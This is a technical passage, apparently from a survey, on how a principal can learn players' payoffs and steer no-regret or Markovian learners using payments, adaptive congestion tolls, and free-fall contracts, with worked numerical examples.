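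The principal can find these payments without knowing the utilities. After each round it lowers the payment on each action in proportion to the probability with which the learner played it, then adjusts all the payments to restore the average of 1. This is projected gradient descent, so the principal has no regret either. Had it paid $1-u_a$ throughout, the learner would have averaged exactly 1, so the learner's actual average is at most slightly higher. The learner's own lack of regret means that no fixed action would have earned much more than that. If $\bar p_a$ is the average payment on action $a$, then

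$$u_a+\bar p_a\le 1+\delta\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where $\delta$ shrinks towards zero. These totals average exactly 1 across the actions, so if none is far above 1, none can be far below it. The average payments thus reveal the utilities.

In the example, the average payments approach 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B. The learner's memory doesn't distort the estimate because the estimate uses the whole history. After $T$ rounds, A's cumulative lead over B equals $T$ times the difference between 0.1 and the average extra payment for B. If the lead stays small compared with $T$, the average extra payment must be close to 0.1.

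If the learner has $m$ actions and regret of at most $C\sqrt T$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can avoid this scaling, because a learner that is allowed some regret can act as if its payoffs were slightly different, making it indistinguishable from a learner that really has those payoffs. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the principal needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is 2,500 when $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

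Learning also costs the principal money in every round, and in some games this is unavoidable. Suppose one player can shut down the game for everyone else and earns 1 by doing so. The principal then has to pay that player 1 every round it wants to observe the others.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Behaviour reveals only the differences between a player's payoffs from different actions, so even with perfect estimates the principal cannot tell strategically equivalent games apart. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ between them by an amount that depends only on what the other players do.

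The difference does not affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it can affect which equilibrium is better for the players. Take the stag hunt from the previous section and subtract 0.7 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Hunting stag is still the better choice exactly when the partner hunts stag with probability above two thirds, but both hunters now prefer the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium. A principal that wants to make the players better off therefore cannot learn from their choices which equilibrium to steer them toward, and needs some other source of information about their welfare.

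### Separating several players

With several players, each player's payoff depends on the others' actions, so the principal has to hold those actions fixed while it measures one player's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues do this with private signals. To learn how the first hunter values stag and hare when the second hunts stag, the principal signals "stag" to the second hunter and pays 2 for obeying. The game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so obeying is better by at least 1. The first hunter gets a special signal that marks the rounds in which the principal is measuring its payoffs, and the principal runs the single-learner method on those rounds. It repeats this for each player and each combination of the others' actions, which takes four phases in the stag hunt.

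The method assumes that players have no regret under each signal separately. If they had no regret only overall, a player could earn more than any fixed action would have earned it while the principal was measuring someone else, and the guarantee would then not constrain that player when the principal measured it. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a principal can learn about several players from payments alone.

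### The most a principal can get

A principal that does not know the game cannot name a target equilibrium in advance, so Zhang and colleagues give it a payoff of its own to maximise. They define a correlated equilibrium with payments as a rule for recommending actions, together with promised payments, such that no player gains by disobeying once the payments count. Its value to the principal is

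$$F(\mu,P)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Bigl[U_0(a)-\sum_iP_i(a,a)\Bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of recommendations, $U_0$ is the principal's payoff from the players' actions, and $P_i(a,a)$ is what player $i$ receives when everyone obeys the recommendation $a$.

Payments need not shrink to zero in this setting. If the principal gets 1 whenever the learner in the example plays B and nothing otherwise, it does best to pay 0.1 every round forever, keeping 0.9 per round.

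Making payments depend on recommendations as well as actions can also help. Suppose two players choose X or Y. The first wants their choices to differ, the second wants them to match, and the principal must prevent both from choosing X. It can recommend the other three outcomes equally often and pay the second player 1 for choosing X when told to, which costs a third of a unit per round on average. If the principal paid for the action alone, the second player would also choose X when told to choose Y. Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme that pays for actions alone costs as little.

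Let $F^*$ be the highest value of $F$ in a given game. Against some no-regret learners, no principal can average more than $F^*$ plus a vanishing amount, even if it knows the game. A principal that doesn't know the payoffs at first can get within order $T^{-1/4}$ of $F^*$ against any learners that have no regret under each signal. It first learns the payoffs, then computes the best scheme with a linear program, and adds a little to the payments to cover its estimation errors. Against some mean-based learners, a principal can do better than such worst-case limits.

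### Learning and steering at the same time

This method learns first and steers afterwards, and it applies only to games in which all players move once, at the same time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues asked in their 2023 paper whether a principal that sees only players' moves could steer them to its best equilibrium while still working out what that equilibrium is. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar answer yes for players that keep a separate memory for each context, which is a label the principal shows a player before a round.

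They return to binary search but test two payments at each step and give every test a new context, so that the learner starts each one afresh. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the first two tests pay 0.25 and 0.75 for B. If the regret constant $C$ is 1, each test lasts 256 rounds. In both tests, the learner plays B in at least three quarters of the rounds, which shows that the gap is at most one third once the principal allows for error. The next two payments are about 0.083 and 0.25. The smaller is so close to the true gap that the learner may divide its play between the actions and reveal little, but the larger gives a clear result. At least one of the two payments is always far enough from the gap to be informative, and the range of possible gaps shrinks by at least a sixth at each step.

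In a game with several moves, the principal estimates the value of each action at each decision point when everyone otherwise follows a fixed plan. The bound on the number of rounds needed to study a decision point grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching it, so a point reached 1% of the time can take 100 times as many rounds as one reached 10% of the time. The principal must also repeat the tests for every combination of complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

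The full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, spreads these tests out, using about $t^{3/4}$ of the first $t$ rounds for learning, or 3.2% of the first million. In the other rounds, the principal recommends moves one at a time as play proceeds and stops advising any player who disobeys. The principal chooses the recommendations by running two no-regret algorithms against each other on its current estimates. One searches for recommendations that serve the principal, and the other searches for the most profitable way to disobey them.

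The payments follow the earlier rule for a principal that sees only realised moves. With two players and a million rounds, the small bonus is about 0.18 and the large payment about 90. With high probability, the directness gap shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ and average payments as $T^{-1/8}$, the same rates as under that rule, up to logarithmic factors. The optimality gap, how far the principal's average payoff falls short of its best equilibrium without payments, also shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$.

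Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on the original form of the stag hunt above and on two-player Kuhn poker. In the stag hunt, the principal's payoff was the average of the two hunters' payoffs, so it had welfare information that it could not have learned from their choices. Over 20 runs, the players began to follow the recommendations after their first few updates. Because the early recommendations were close to random, the players moved towards even odds at first, then towards stag as the recommendations improved. In 10 runs of Kuhn poker, average payments and both gaps fluctuated early on, then fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds. These averages exclude the learning rounds, in which the principal also pays.

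Software can easily keep separate memories, for example by running one copy of a learning algorithm per context. It is a strong assumption that people do so, or programs that apply what they learned in one situation to the next. If a learner carried its running totals into a new context, a payment test could give a clear but wrong answer, as in the failed binary search. Later tests are longer, which reduces the effect of what the learner carries over, but the theorem does not bound the remaining error. All the players in the experiments kept separate memories, and Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as future work.

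### When the learning rule is unknown

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the principal knows the players' payoffs but not how they learn. The players are Markovian, meaning that their next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current rewards, including payments. Huang and colleagues chose this model partly because people tend to give recent experience too much weight. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size is Markovian because its current probabilities contain all the information it keeps about the past. A learner that best-responds to the latest payoffs is also Markovian, although it can have high regret.

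The principal has a finite list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one, and it can simulate all of them. It gets only one run of $T$ steps with the real players and cannot reset them. It wants their final strategy to be close to the target at a reasonable cost. The target need not be an equilibrium, so the players may drift away from it after the payments end.

When the principal knows that the players use a form of multiplicative weights, it can bring them as close as it likes to any target, given enough steps and a high enough limit on payments. It sets the payments so that each action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its target probability divided by its current probability. This makes actions that the players use too little more attractive, and the incentive weakens as the players approach the target. If the principal doesn't know the rule, it can still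 identify the rule first and then steer, provided that some payment makes players respond differently enough under the candidate rules to tell them apart.

If the principal has a short list of candidate models of the learners, it can assign each a probability and update the probabilities at every step. Huang and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt with learners whose average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. They counted a run as a success if the final outcome was within 0.01 of the best.

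| Principal's strategy | Learning rate 0.7 | Learning rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% success, cost 10.6 | 100% success, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13% success, cost 7.6 | 100% success, cost 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% success, cost 10.5 | 99% success, cost 6.1 |

A wrong guess either wasted money or usually failed. Updating the guess mostly avoided both problems, but it was less reliable with the slower learners than a strategy designed for them.

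When the list of possible learning rules is long, Huang and colleagues train one strategy to identify the rule quickly and another to steer the players once it is known. They tested this on ten players who had to cooperate. Some were "avaricious", meaning that they learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which gave them longer to collect the payments. Each player could be one of three types, so there were 59,049 possible combinations. The trained strategy identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, whereas varying the payments at random took more than 300.

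*Learning and Steering Game Dynamics Towards Desirable Outcomes* (Canyakmaz and colleagues, 2024) uses random exploration. According to Huang and colleagues, the method perturbs the players at random, fits their learning rule by regression with constraints from side information, and then uses control methods to direct them. Huang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of this method, not the original, in the ten-player game, and it ended much further from the target than their method did.

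### Steering by moves alone

A leader that can only choose its own moves is much more limited. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar report that such a leader cannot learn the follower's utilities unless it knows the details of the follower's learning algorithm or the problem satisfies certain regularity conditions. To approach the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, the leader had to know where the follower would switch actions, and this result means that it cannot always find that out by playing.

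Suppose a follower prefers Left to Right by the same margin whatever the leader does. It plays Left whether the margin is 0.1 or 0.9, so the leader cannot tell which it is by changing its own move. The leader can find out by offering a payment for Right, because the follower switches once the payment exceeds the margin.

### Learners that feign other preferences

If payments depend on what a player seems to value, the player may gain by pretending to value something else. Avaricious players follow a fixed rule, but a strategic player could choose whom to imitate. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that subsidises a green option, such as cycling, and offers more to people who seem to need more persuading. In earlier models, people could report a false profile. In this one, the regulator infers the profile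 from past choices, so people who want a larger subsidy have to behave like someone else and give up options they prefer.

The gain from feigning comes from larger subsidies, and the cost comes from choosing against one's own preferences. Let $c$ be the smallest cost per round and $R$ the difference that the highest subsidy, compared with the lowest, would make to the imitator's expected payoff. Let $D$ measure how different the imitator's choices look from honest ones in a single round. Araldo and colleagues prove that feigning does not pay in any round $t$ with

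$$t<1+\frac{2}{D}\Bigl(\frac{c}{R}\Bigr)^2.$$

A smaller $D$ extends the guarantee. A regulator that has trouble telling people apart personalises subsidies less accurately, but is also harder to mislead with a false profile.

The guarantee may last only a few rounds. Suppose someone values cycling at 1 more than driving and, because their choices are partly random, cycles 73% of the time without a subsidy. They could imitate a person who is indifferent and cycles 50% of the time. For a suitable value of cleaner air, the regulator's best subsidies in this model are 0 for the keen cyclist and 0.5 for the indifferent person. Then $c$ is 0.23, $R$ is 0.43 and $D$ is 0.11, so the guarantee covers only the first six rounds. Once the regulator believes the imitator is indifferent, the imitator averages 0.93 per round, compared with 0.73 for honest behaviour.

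Araldo and colleagues also simulated travellers using data on journeys in London. Feigning left travellers worse off when the regulator had to learn from their choices, but better off when it accepted false profiles at once. However, the three subsidies were £0, £0.10 and £0.90, so there was little to gain from feigning.

The model also assumes that an imitator keeps up one false profile and does not plan ahead. In the cycling example, someone who planned ahead could convince the regulator, then go back to cycling as often as they liked and collect the larger subsidy until the regulator changed its mind. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, consider an agent that does plan ahead and may misreport its private information to mislead the principal. Their algorithm uses delays to make such an agent behave almost as if it cared only about the current round. The principal's total shortfall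 from its best policy then grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Delay works because the agent discounts the future. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a gain of 1 that arrives 50 rounds later is worth about 0.005 now, so even a small immediate loss outweighs it. An agent that valued all rounds equally would not be worse off for waiting.

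## Tolls that adjust while drivers learn their routes

A road operator does not need to know what each driver values if it can measure the delay each driver causes to everyone else. Suppose two routes lead to the same place. The first takes time $x$ when a share $x$ of the drivers use it, and the second always takes 1. Without tolls, everyone takes the first route because it is never slower, so the average journey takes 1. If the drivers split equally, half would take 0.5 and half would take 1. The average would be 3/4, the lowest possible, but the split would not last because anyone on the second route could save time by switching.

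The delay a driver causes other drivers is an externality, a harm to people other than the one who made the choice. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) study an operator that charges players for the externalities of their current behaviour and keeps revising the charges while the players learn.

### The toll on the first route

An extra driver on a road that carries $w$ drivers slows each of them by $l'(w)$, the slope of the road's travel time, so the externality is $w\,l'(w)$. This comes to $x$ on the first route and 0 on the second. If the first route has a toll $p$ and the drivers have settled into equilibrium, the two routes cost the same in total, so $x+p=1$ and $x=1-p$. At each update the operator moves the toll a fraction $b$ of the way towards the externality:

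$$p_{\text{next}}=p+b(x-p)=p+b(1-2p).$$

With $b=0.2$, the toll goes 0, 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and tends to 0.5, where the drivers split equally.

A driver on the first route then spends 0.5 in time and 0.5 in toll. For every driver, time plus toll still equals 1, as it did without tolls, so the drivers gain only if the operator returns the revenue to them. The operator also has to keep the toll in place, because the equal split would end without it. Payments to the stag hunters, by contrast, could vanish on average because their target was already an equilibrium.

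### The two updates

In general form, let $x$ be the players' joint strategy at step $k$ and $p$ the incentives. Their next values are

$$x_{\text{next}}=x+\gamma_k\,\bigl(f(x,p)-x\bigr),\qquad p_{\text{next}}=p+\beta_k\,\bigl(e(x)-p\bigr).$$

The function $f$ gives the strategies that the players are moving towards, such as their best responses, and $e$ gives the externalities. The step sizes $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ set how far the players' strategies and the operator's incentives move, respectively. The operator does not need to know $f$, but $f$ must leave the players' strategies unchanged exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium under the current incentives.

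The formula for $e$ depends on the kind of game. An atomic game has a finite number of players, each large enough to affect the others. Player $i$ chooses a number $x_i$ and bears a cost of $\ell_i(x)+p_ix_i$. With $\Phi$ as the social cost, the externality is

$$e_i(x)=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a non-atomic game each player is negligible, like a single driver in a city. If $x^j$ is the mass of players who choose action $j$, each of them bears $\ell^j(x)+p^j$, and the externality is

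$$e^j(x)=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x^j}-\ell^j(x).$$

The atomic version subtracts the player's marginal cost, because the player decides how much to do. The non-atomic version subtracts the whole cost of the action, because a driver either takes a route or doesn't. On the first route, one more driver adds $2x$ to total travel time and bears $x$ of it, so the other drivers bear the remaining $x$.

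For an atomic example, suppose two households would each like to use 2 units of electricity, and household $i$ suffers discomfort of $(x_i-2)^2/2$ if it uses $x_i$ instead. Generating the power costs $(x_1+x_2)^2/2$, and the social cost $\Phi$ is the sum of this and both households' discomfort. Each household's externality is $x_1+x_2$, because its discomfort cancels out. The operator can therefore set the price from total consumption without knowing how much discomfort anyone feels. At the optimum, the price is 4/3 and each household uses 2/3 of a unit. The social cost is then 8/3, compared with 8 when power is free.

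### Why the updates can stop only at the optimum

At a fixed point, neither update changes anything. The players are therefore at a Nash equilibrium, and every incentive equals the corresponding externality. In an atomic game this means

$$\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial x_i}+p_i=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_i}\quad\text{for every player }i.$$

Each player's total cost now changes with its own action exactly as the social cost does. No player can lower its own cost by a small change in its action, so no such change lowers the social cost either. If $\Phi$ is strictly convex, this is true only at its minimum.

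The non-atomic argument is similar. At a fixed point, a route's total cost equals the increase in social cost from adding one more driver to it. Drivers use only the routes with the lowest total cost, so moving a few of them elsewhere cannot reduce the social cost.

Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the players have exactly one equilibrium under any incentives, and that this equilibrium varies continuously with the incentives. If the set of possible strategies is also bounded, there is exactly one fixed point. The model does not cover the stag hunt, which has several equilibria.

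### What two timescales add to the proof

The fixed-point argument does not show that the updates converge to the fixed point. The tolls and the players' behaviour each move towards a target that depends on the other, which makes the joint process hard to analyse. Maheshwari and colleagues require the step-size ratio $\beta_k/\gamma_k$ to go to zero, so that tolls eventually change much more slowly than behaviour. The step sizes must also have infinite sums, so that the process can't stall early, and their squares must have finite sums, so that the errors from moving in discrete steps die out.

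One permitted choice of step sizes is $\gamma_k=k^{-0.6}$ for the players and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$ for the operator. The operator's step size is then about 6% of the players' after 1,000 iterations and 0.4% after a million.

The first stage of the proof treats the incentives as fixed and assumes that the players converge to the equilibrium $x^*(p)$ from any starting point. This is a stronger condition than no regret, which constrains only average play. Earlier results prove convergence in some settings, such as for best responses in zero-sum games.

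In the second stage, the players are always close to equilibrium, so the incentives approximately follow

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=e(x^*(p))-p.$$

For the two routes this is $dp/dt=1-2p$ for tolls between 0 and 1, and the toll tends to 0.5 from any starting value.

Convergence is global, meaning it happens from any starting strategies and incentives, if this equation leads to the optimal incentives from any starting point and the updates stay bounded. For local convergence, the equation only has to lead there from nearby starting points, but the incentives must start close to their optimal values, the players must start close to the matching equilibrium, and the step sizes and their ratio must stay below certain limits.

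For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove only local convergence. They assume that travel time on every road is a strictly increasing, convex function of traffic, and that at the optimal tolls every cheapest route carries some traffic. An operator that starts with no tolls may be too far from the optimal tolls for the theorem to apply. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-route example, because the second route's travel time is constant, but the calculation above does.

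They prove global convergence for some atomic games with quadratic costs, where the operator wants each player's action to match a target. Once the players are at equilibrium, the update raises the charge on anyone who does more than their target and lowers it on anyone who does less. For two identical players, the main condition is that each player's marginal cost depends more strongly on its own action than on the other's.

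### When tolls move too fast

The proof relies on separate timescales, but tolls can converge without them. Suppose the drivers in the two-route example all start on the first route and move a fifth of the way towards the equilibrium split at every step. If the toll also moves by a fifth, it overshoots to about 0.65 and then settles at 0.5. If it moves by a fiftieth, it rises to 0.5 without overshooting.

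The toll needs smaller steps to settle when congestion is steeper. If the first route takes $x^4$, its externality is $4x^4$ and its best toll is 0.8. With drivers at equilibrium and $b=0.1$, the toll goes 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, approaching 0.8. With $b=0.5$, it ends up alternating between 0.57 and 1.14, and the higher toll empties the first route every other step. The average journey then takes 0.77, compared with 0.47 at the optimum. Step sizes that shrink, as the theorem requires, would eventually end this cycle.

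Real traffic is also random. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, model parallel roads on which drivers arrive and leave at random and mostly choose the cheaper roads. At each step an average fraction $\mu$ of the traffic leaves, and the tolls move a fixed fraction $a$ of the way towards the externalities. In the long run, the mean squared distance of traffic and tolls from their optimal values is at most of order

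$$\mu+\frac{a}{\mu}.$$

The bound gets worse as the tolls adjust faster relative to the traffic, but the actual outcome may not, since this is only an upper bound. In a simulation of six roads with $\mu=0.05$ and $a=0.0015$, the tolls brought traffic close to the optimum. Without tolls, drivers crowded onto the three cheapest roads.

There is also a practical reason to adjust tolls slowly. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* that frequent changes could destabilise a system and discourage people from taking part.

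### What the operator must observe

On a road network, the operator needs to know the traffic on each road and how quickly travel time there rises as traffic increases. It can then set each road's toll separately, without knowing where drivers are going or how they choose their routes. The model assumes that every driver trades time against money at the same rate. If some drivers are in more of a hurry than others, the operator can't tell from traffic counts alone how much they would pay to avoid a delay.

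In other games the operator may need more information, namely the marginal social cost and either each player's marginal cost (in an atomic game) or the cost of each action (in a non-atomic game). It needs these only at the players' current behaviour, but private costs may still be hard to observe. Maheshwari and colleagues leave open how to estimate them from the players' strategies alone.

### Following the gradient of social cost

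An operator can change the incentives in the direction that most reduces the social cost at equilibrium, $\Phi(x^*(p))$, instead of charging for externalities. To find that direction, the operator needs to know how the equilibrium would shift when the incentives change, which usually means knowing how each player's marginal cost responds to everyone's actions. A neural network that learns to set incentives can follow the same kind of gradient.

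In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) use the players' current strategies to estimate how the equilibrium would shift, so the designer doesn't have to wait for a new equilibrium before each change. Their method computed emission taxes for 100 firms in 2.1 seconds, while two methods that solved for the equilibrium every time took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds.

The designer and the players both update in every round, but the designer's steps must shrink faster than the players'. When Liu and colleagues tested four settings on congestion pricing, step sizes chosen this way gave the fastest and steadiest convergence. In one of the other settings, the drivers' steps shrank faster than the designer's.

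Their guarantee of reaching the optimum assumes that the equilibrium social cost is a strongly convex function of the incentives. Maheshwari and colleagues give a simple counterexample to this assumption. Two roads each take a time equal to their share of the traffic, so the best split is equal and the average journey then takes 1/2. With tolls $p_1$ and $p_2$, the average time at equilibrium is

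$$\frac{1+(p_1-p_2)^2}{2}\quad\text{if }|p_1-p_2|\le 1,\qquad\text{and }1\text{ otherwise.}$$

If the tolls are 2 and 0, everyone takes the second road, and a small change in either toll doesn't change anyone's route. The gradient is therefore zero, so a gradient method leaves the tolls unchanged, and journeys stay twice as long as they need to be. Externality updates with $b=0.2$ change the tolls to 1.6 and 0.2, then to 1.28 and 0.36. Some drivers then return to the first road, and both tolls converge to 0.5.

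The example doesn't show that gradient methods usually fail. A gradient method that takes small steps would find the optimum here from any starting gap below 1, and Liu and colleagues say their method can still reach a local minimum when the problem isn't convex. Gradients are also useful for problems that the externality updates don't cover. Liu and colleagues' congestion test allowed tolls on only 20 roads of the Sioux Falls network, whereas the externality updates set a toll on every road. Maheshwari and colleagues leave the case where the social cost depends on the incentives to future work.

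The cost of incentives can also create local optima. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues study a leader that pays a follower and estimates the gradient from the follower's behaviour, without learning its rewards. In one example, the follower chooses between an option worth 1 to it and an option worth nothing to it, and the leader gains 1 if the follower picks the worthless one. The follower's choices are slightly random, and the leader's cost equals the payment it sets. Paying nothing is best, but a gradient method that starts with a payment above about 0.8 will settle at 1.2, where the follower picks the leader's preferred option 89% of the time and the leader loses 0.32 overall.

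### Changing incentives as fast as behaviour

In *Adaptive Incentive Design*, Ratliff and Fiez (2018) have the planner reset the incentives every round instead of adjusting them slowly. The planner updates its estimates of the players' cost parameters from their latest responses, then chooses incentives that would produce the target if those estimates were right.

In the original two-route example, suppose the operator wants an equal split and knows that the first route's travel time is some constant times its traffic. With a toll of 0.2, 80% of drivers take that route, so the constant must be $(1-0.2)/0.8=1$, and the operator can set the toll to 0.5 at once. But if drivers are slow to adjust and 90% are still on the first route, the same calculation gives a constant of 0.89 and a toll of 0.56.

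Ratliff and Fiez's theorems therefore assume that the players either are at an equilibrium in every round or follow an update rule whose form the planner knows. Without noise, the planner's estimates can converge exponentially fast if the players' behaviour keeps varying enough to reveal every parameter. This condition, called persistent excitation, conflicts with the planner's aim, because behaviour stops varying once it settles at the target.

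*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) relaxes the condition by alternating between incentives that test the players and incentives based on the current estimates. The estimation error shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$, and the squared shortfalls in social cost add up to at most order $\sqrt t\log t$, so their average goes to zero. The players' costs can stay private, but the planner must know the general form of their marginal costs, and the players must reach an equilibrium in response to each new incentive. The slower externality updates give players time to learn, but the operator must be able to observe the externalities.

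## A contract that first pays and then stops paying

The road operator in the previous section had to keep its toll because drivers would otherwise have gone back to the crowded route. An employer whose worker learns from accumulated experience can sometimes do better by stopping the incentive partway through. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an employer should time its payments.

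### Paying a share of the reward

In their model, a principal hires a learner to attempt the same project in each of $T$ rounds. The principal cannot see how much effort the learner makes, only whether the project succeeds, so it pays for success. In the main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure is worth nothing. The learner has three actions:

| Action | Cost to the learner | Chance of success |
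|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

A linear contract pays the learner a fixed share $\alpha$ of the project's reward. The learner earns $\alpha/2-1/6$ per round from some effort and $\alpha-1/2$ from full effort. Some effort becomes worthwhile at a share of 1/3, and full effort becomes the better choice at 2/3. Any other share pays more than necessary for the same work, so the principal should offer one of these two. The principal earns 1/3 per round with either share, because it keeps two thirds of a reward that arrives half the time or one third of a reward that arrives every time.

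The learner is indifferent at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, so the principal offers slightly more. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), exceeding the best linear contract by a small amount costs the principal only that amount.

The best fixed contract is the natural benchmark, because repeating it every round earns the principal the Stackelberg value of the game.

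### Paying for half the rounds

Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The table shows the total the learner would have earned by playing each action from the start, leaving out the small extra payment.

| | No effort | Some effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 600 rounds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 900 rounds | 0 | 50 | −50 |
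| After 1,200 rounds | 0 | 0 | −200 |

The small extra payment puts full effort ahead during the first half, so a mean-based learner makes full effort. Once the payments stop, full effort loses 1/2 per round and some effort loses only 1/6, so full effort soon falls behind and the learner switches to some effort. Making no effort would now be better in every round, but some effort built up a lead of 100 over no effort during the paid rounds. That lead takes the remaining 600 rounds to run out.

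The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, for a total of 500, or 5/12 per round. The best fixed contract would have earned it 400. The learner gains 100 in the first half and loses 100 in the second. It would have kept the 100 if it had quit when the payments stopped. Still, it has no regret, because no fixed action would have earned it more than 0.

The same payments in the opposite order would earn the principal nothing. If the principal paid nothing for 600 rounds and then offered 2/3, the total for some effort would fall to −100 and climb back to 0 only in the last round, so the learner would make no effort throughout.

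These figures are limits for long games. In a short game, the learner would spend a noticeable share of the rounds working out which action is ahead.

### Why the payments should come first

In what Guruganesh and colleagues call a free-fall contract, the principal offers one contract for a while and then pays nothing. They proved that when a project can only succeed or fail, no sequence of contracts guarantees the principal a higher long-run average payoff against mean-based learners than the best free-fall contract. The same holds for projects with more outcomes if the principal uses only linear contracts.

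The proof tracks the average share $\bar\alpha$ that the principal has offered so far. After $t$ rounds, an action with expected reward $R$ and cost $c$ has a total of

$$t\,(\bar\alpha R-c).$$

A mean-based learner therefore acts at every point as if it faced a fixed contract with share $\bar\alpha$. In the example, $\bar\alpha$ stays at 2/3 for the first half and then falls to 1/3 by the end. The argument simplifies an arbitrary sequence of contracts without lowering the principal's profit:

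1. While the learner keeps to one action, the principal can replace the shares it offers with their average. For instance, offering the whole reward for 400 rounds and nothing afterwards also earns 500 in the example.
2. When $\bar\alpha$ sits exactly between two actions, a tiny raise gets the learner to choose the more productive one. The principal therefore never needs to start the learner on a lower action and move it up later, since it could have had the higher action from the start.
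3. If the principal still pays something while $\bar\alpha$ is falling, it can move those payments earlier. This keeps the learner on the more productive action for longer. Repeating the step moves all the payments into the first phase.

The principal then only has to choose where $\bar\alpha$ starts and ends, and both should be points at which the learner is indifferent between two actions. In the example, this leaves three candidates: keeping $\bar\alpha$ at 1/3, keeping it at 2/3, or letting it fall from 2/3 to 1/3. A computer can check every pair of start and end points quickly, even when there are many actions.

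With more than two outcomes, a principal can also vary which outcomes it rewards. Free-fall contracts remain the best choice if the principal only scales one contract up and down, but not always if it can change the contract's shape. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which the principal earns at most 0.753 per round with the best free-fall contract, but at least 0.764 with another sequence of contracts. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can compute the best sequence in such cases.

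The principal also has to know the learner's costs to find the indifference points. Guruganesh and colleagues say the principal can easily learn these costs by sampling. That may be optimistic, since a mean-based learner's memory can distort such tests, as it did in the failed binary search.

### When the learner gains too

Under a free-fall contract, the learner ends up with what it would have earned if the principal had offered the final average share all along. It gains if that average is higher than the best fixed share and loses if it is lower. In the example, the final average is 1/3. If the principal would otherwise have paid 2/3, the learner loses the 1/6 per round it would have earned. If the principal would otherwise have paid 1/3, the learner earns nothing either way, so the principal gains without making the learner worse off.

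Both sides can also come out ahead. Suppose a success is worth 4 to the principal and the learner has four actions:

| Action | Cost to the learner | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Low effort | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Medium effort | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2.3 | 1 |

The best fixed contract pays the learner 10% of the reward. The learner exerts low effort and earns nothing after the cost of its effort, while the principal earns 0.9 per round. Medium effort requires a 60% share and high effort 80%, and either would leave the principal with 0.8.

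If the principal instead pays 80% for three quarters of the rounds and then stops, the learner makes high effort while it is paid and medium effort afterwards. The principal averages 1.1 per round and the learner averages 0.5. High effort creates much more value than low effort, but under a fixed contract the learner gets too much of that value for the principal to want high effort. The unpaid rounds let the principal recover some of the money.

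The principal stops paying late enough for the learner to keep a profit, because stopping earlier would not help the principal. If it did stop earlier, the learner would spend the last rounds on low effort, which earns the principal 1 per round, less than the 1.1 it already averages.

Guruganesh and colleagues proved that such cases persist when the payoffs change slightly. In one family of games with $n$ actions, the best free-fall contract multiplies the combined earnings by a factor that grows in proportion to $n$, and the learner's own earnings by one that grows like $\log n$.

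They also say the learner is worse off in many cases. The principal chooses the final average share for its own profit, so any benefit to the learner is a side effect. It lets the share keep falling as long as unpaid work earns it more than it has averaged so far. Learners can do even worse in auctions, where earlier work showed that a seller can take the entire surplus from a mean-based buyer.

### Learners that resist

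The learner in the 1,200-round example has no ordinary regret, but it has swap regret. If it had made no effort in every round where it made some effort, it would have earned 100 more.

A no-swap-regret learner cannot keep making this kind of mistake. Each action it plays must be close to the best response to the average contract over the rounds in which it plays that action. The principal therefore earns no more from those rounds than the best fixed contract would bring, so it cannot average more than 1/3 per round overall.

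Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, calculated how much a principal can gain from a learner that still has a little swap regret. If no payment exceeds $P$, the principal's average is at most

$$U^*+\frac{P}{G}\times(\text{swap regret per round}),$$

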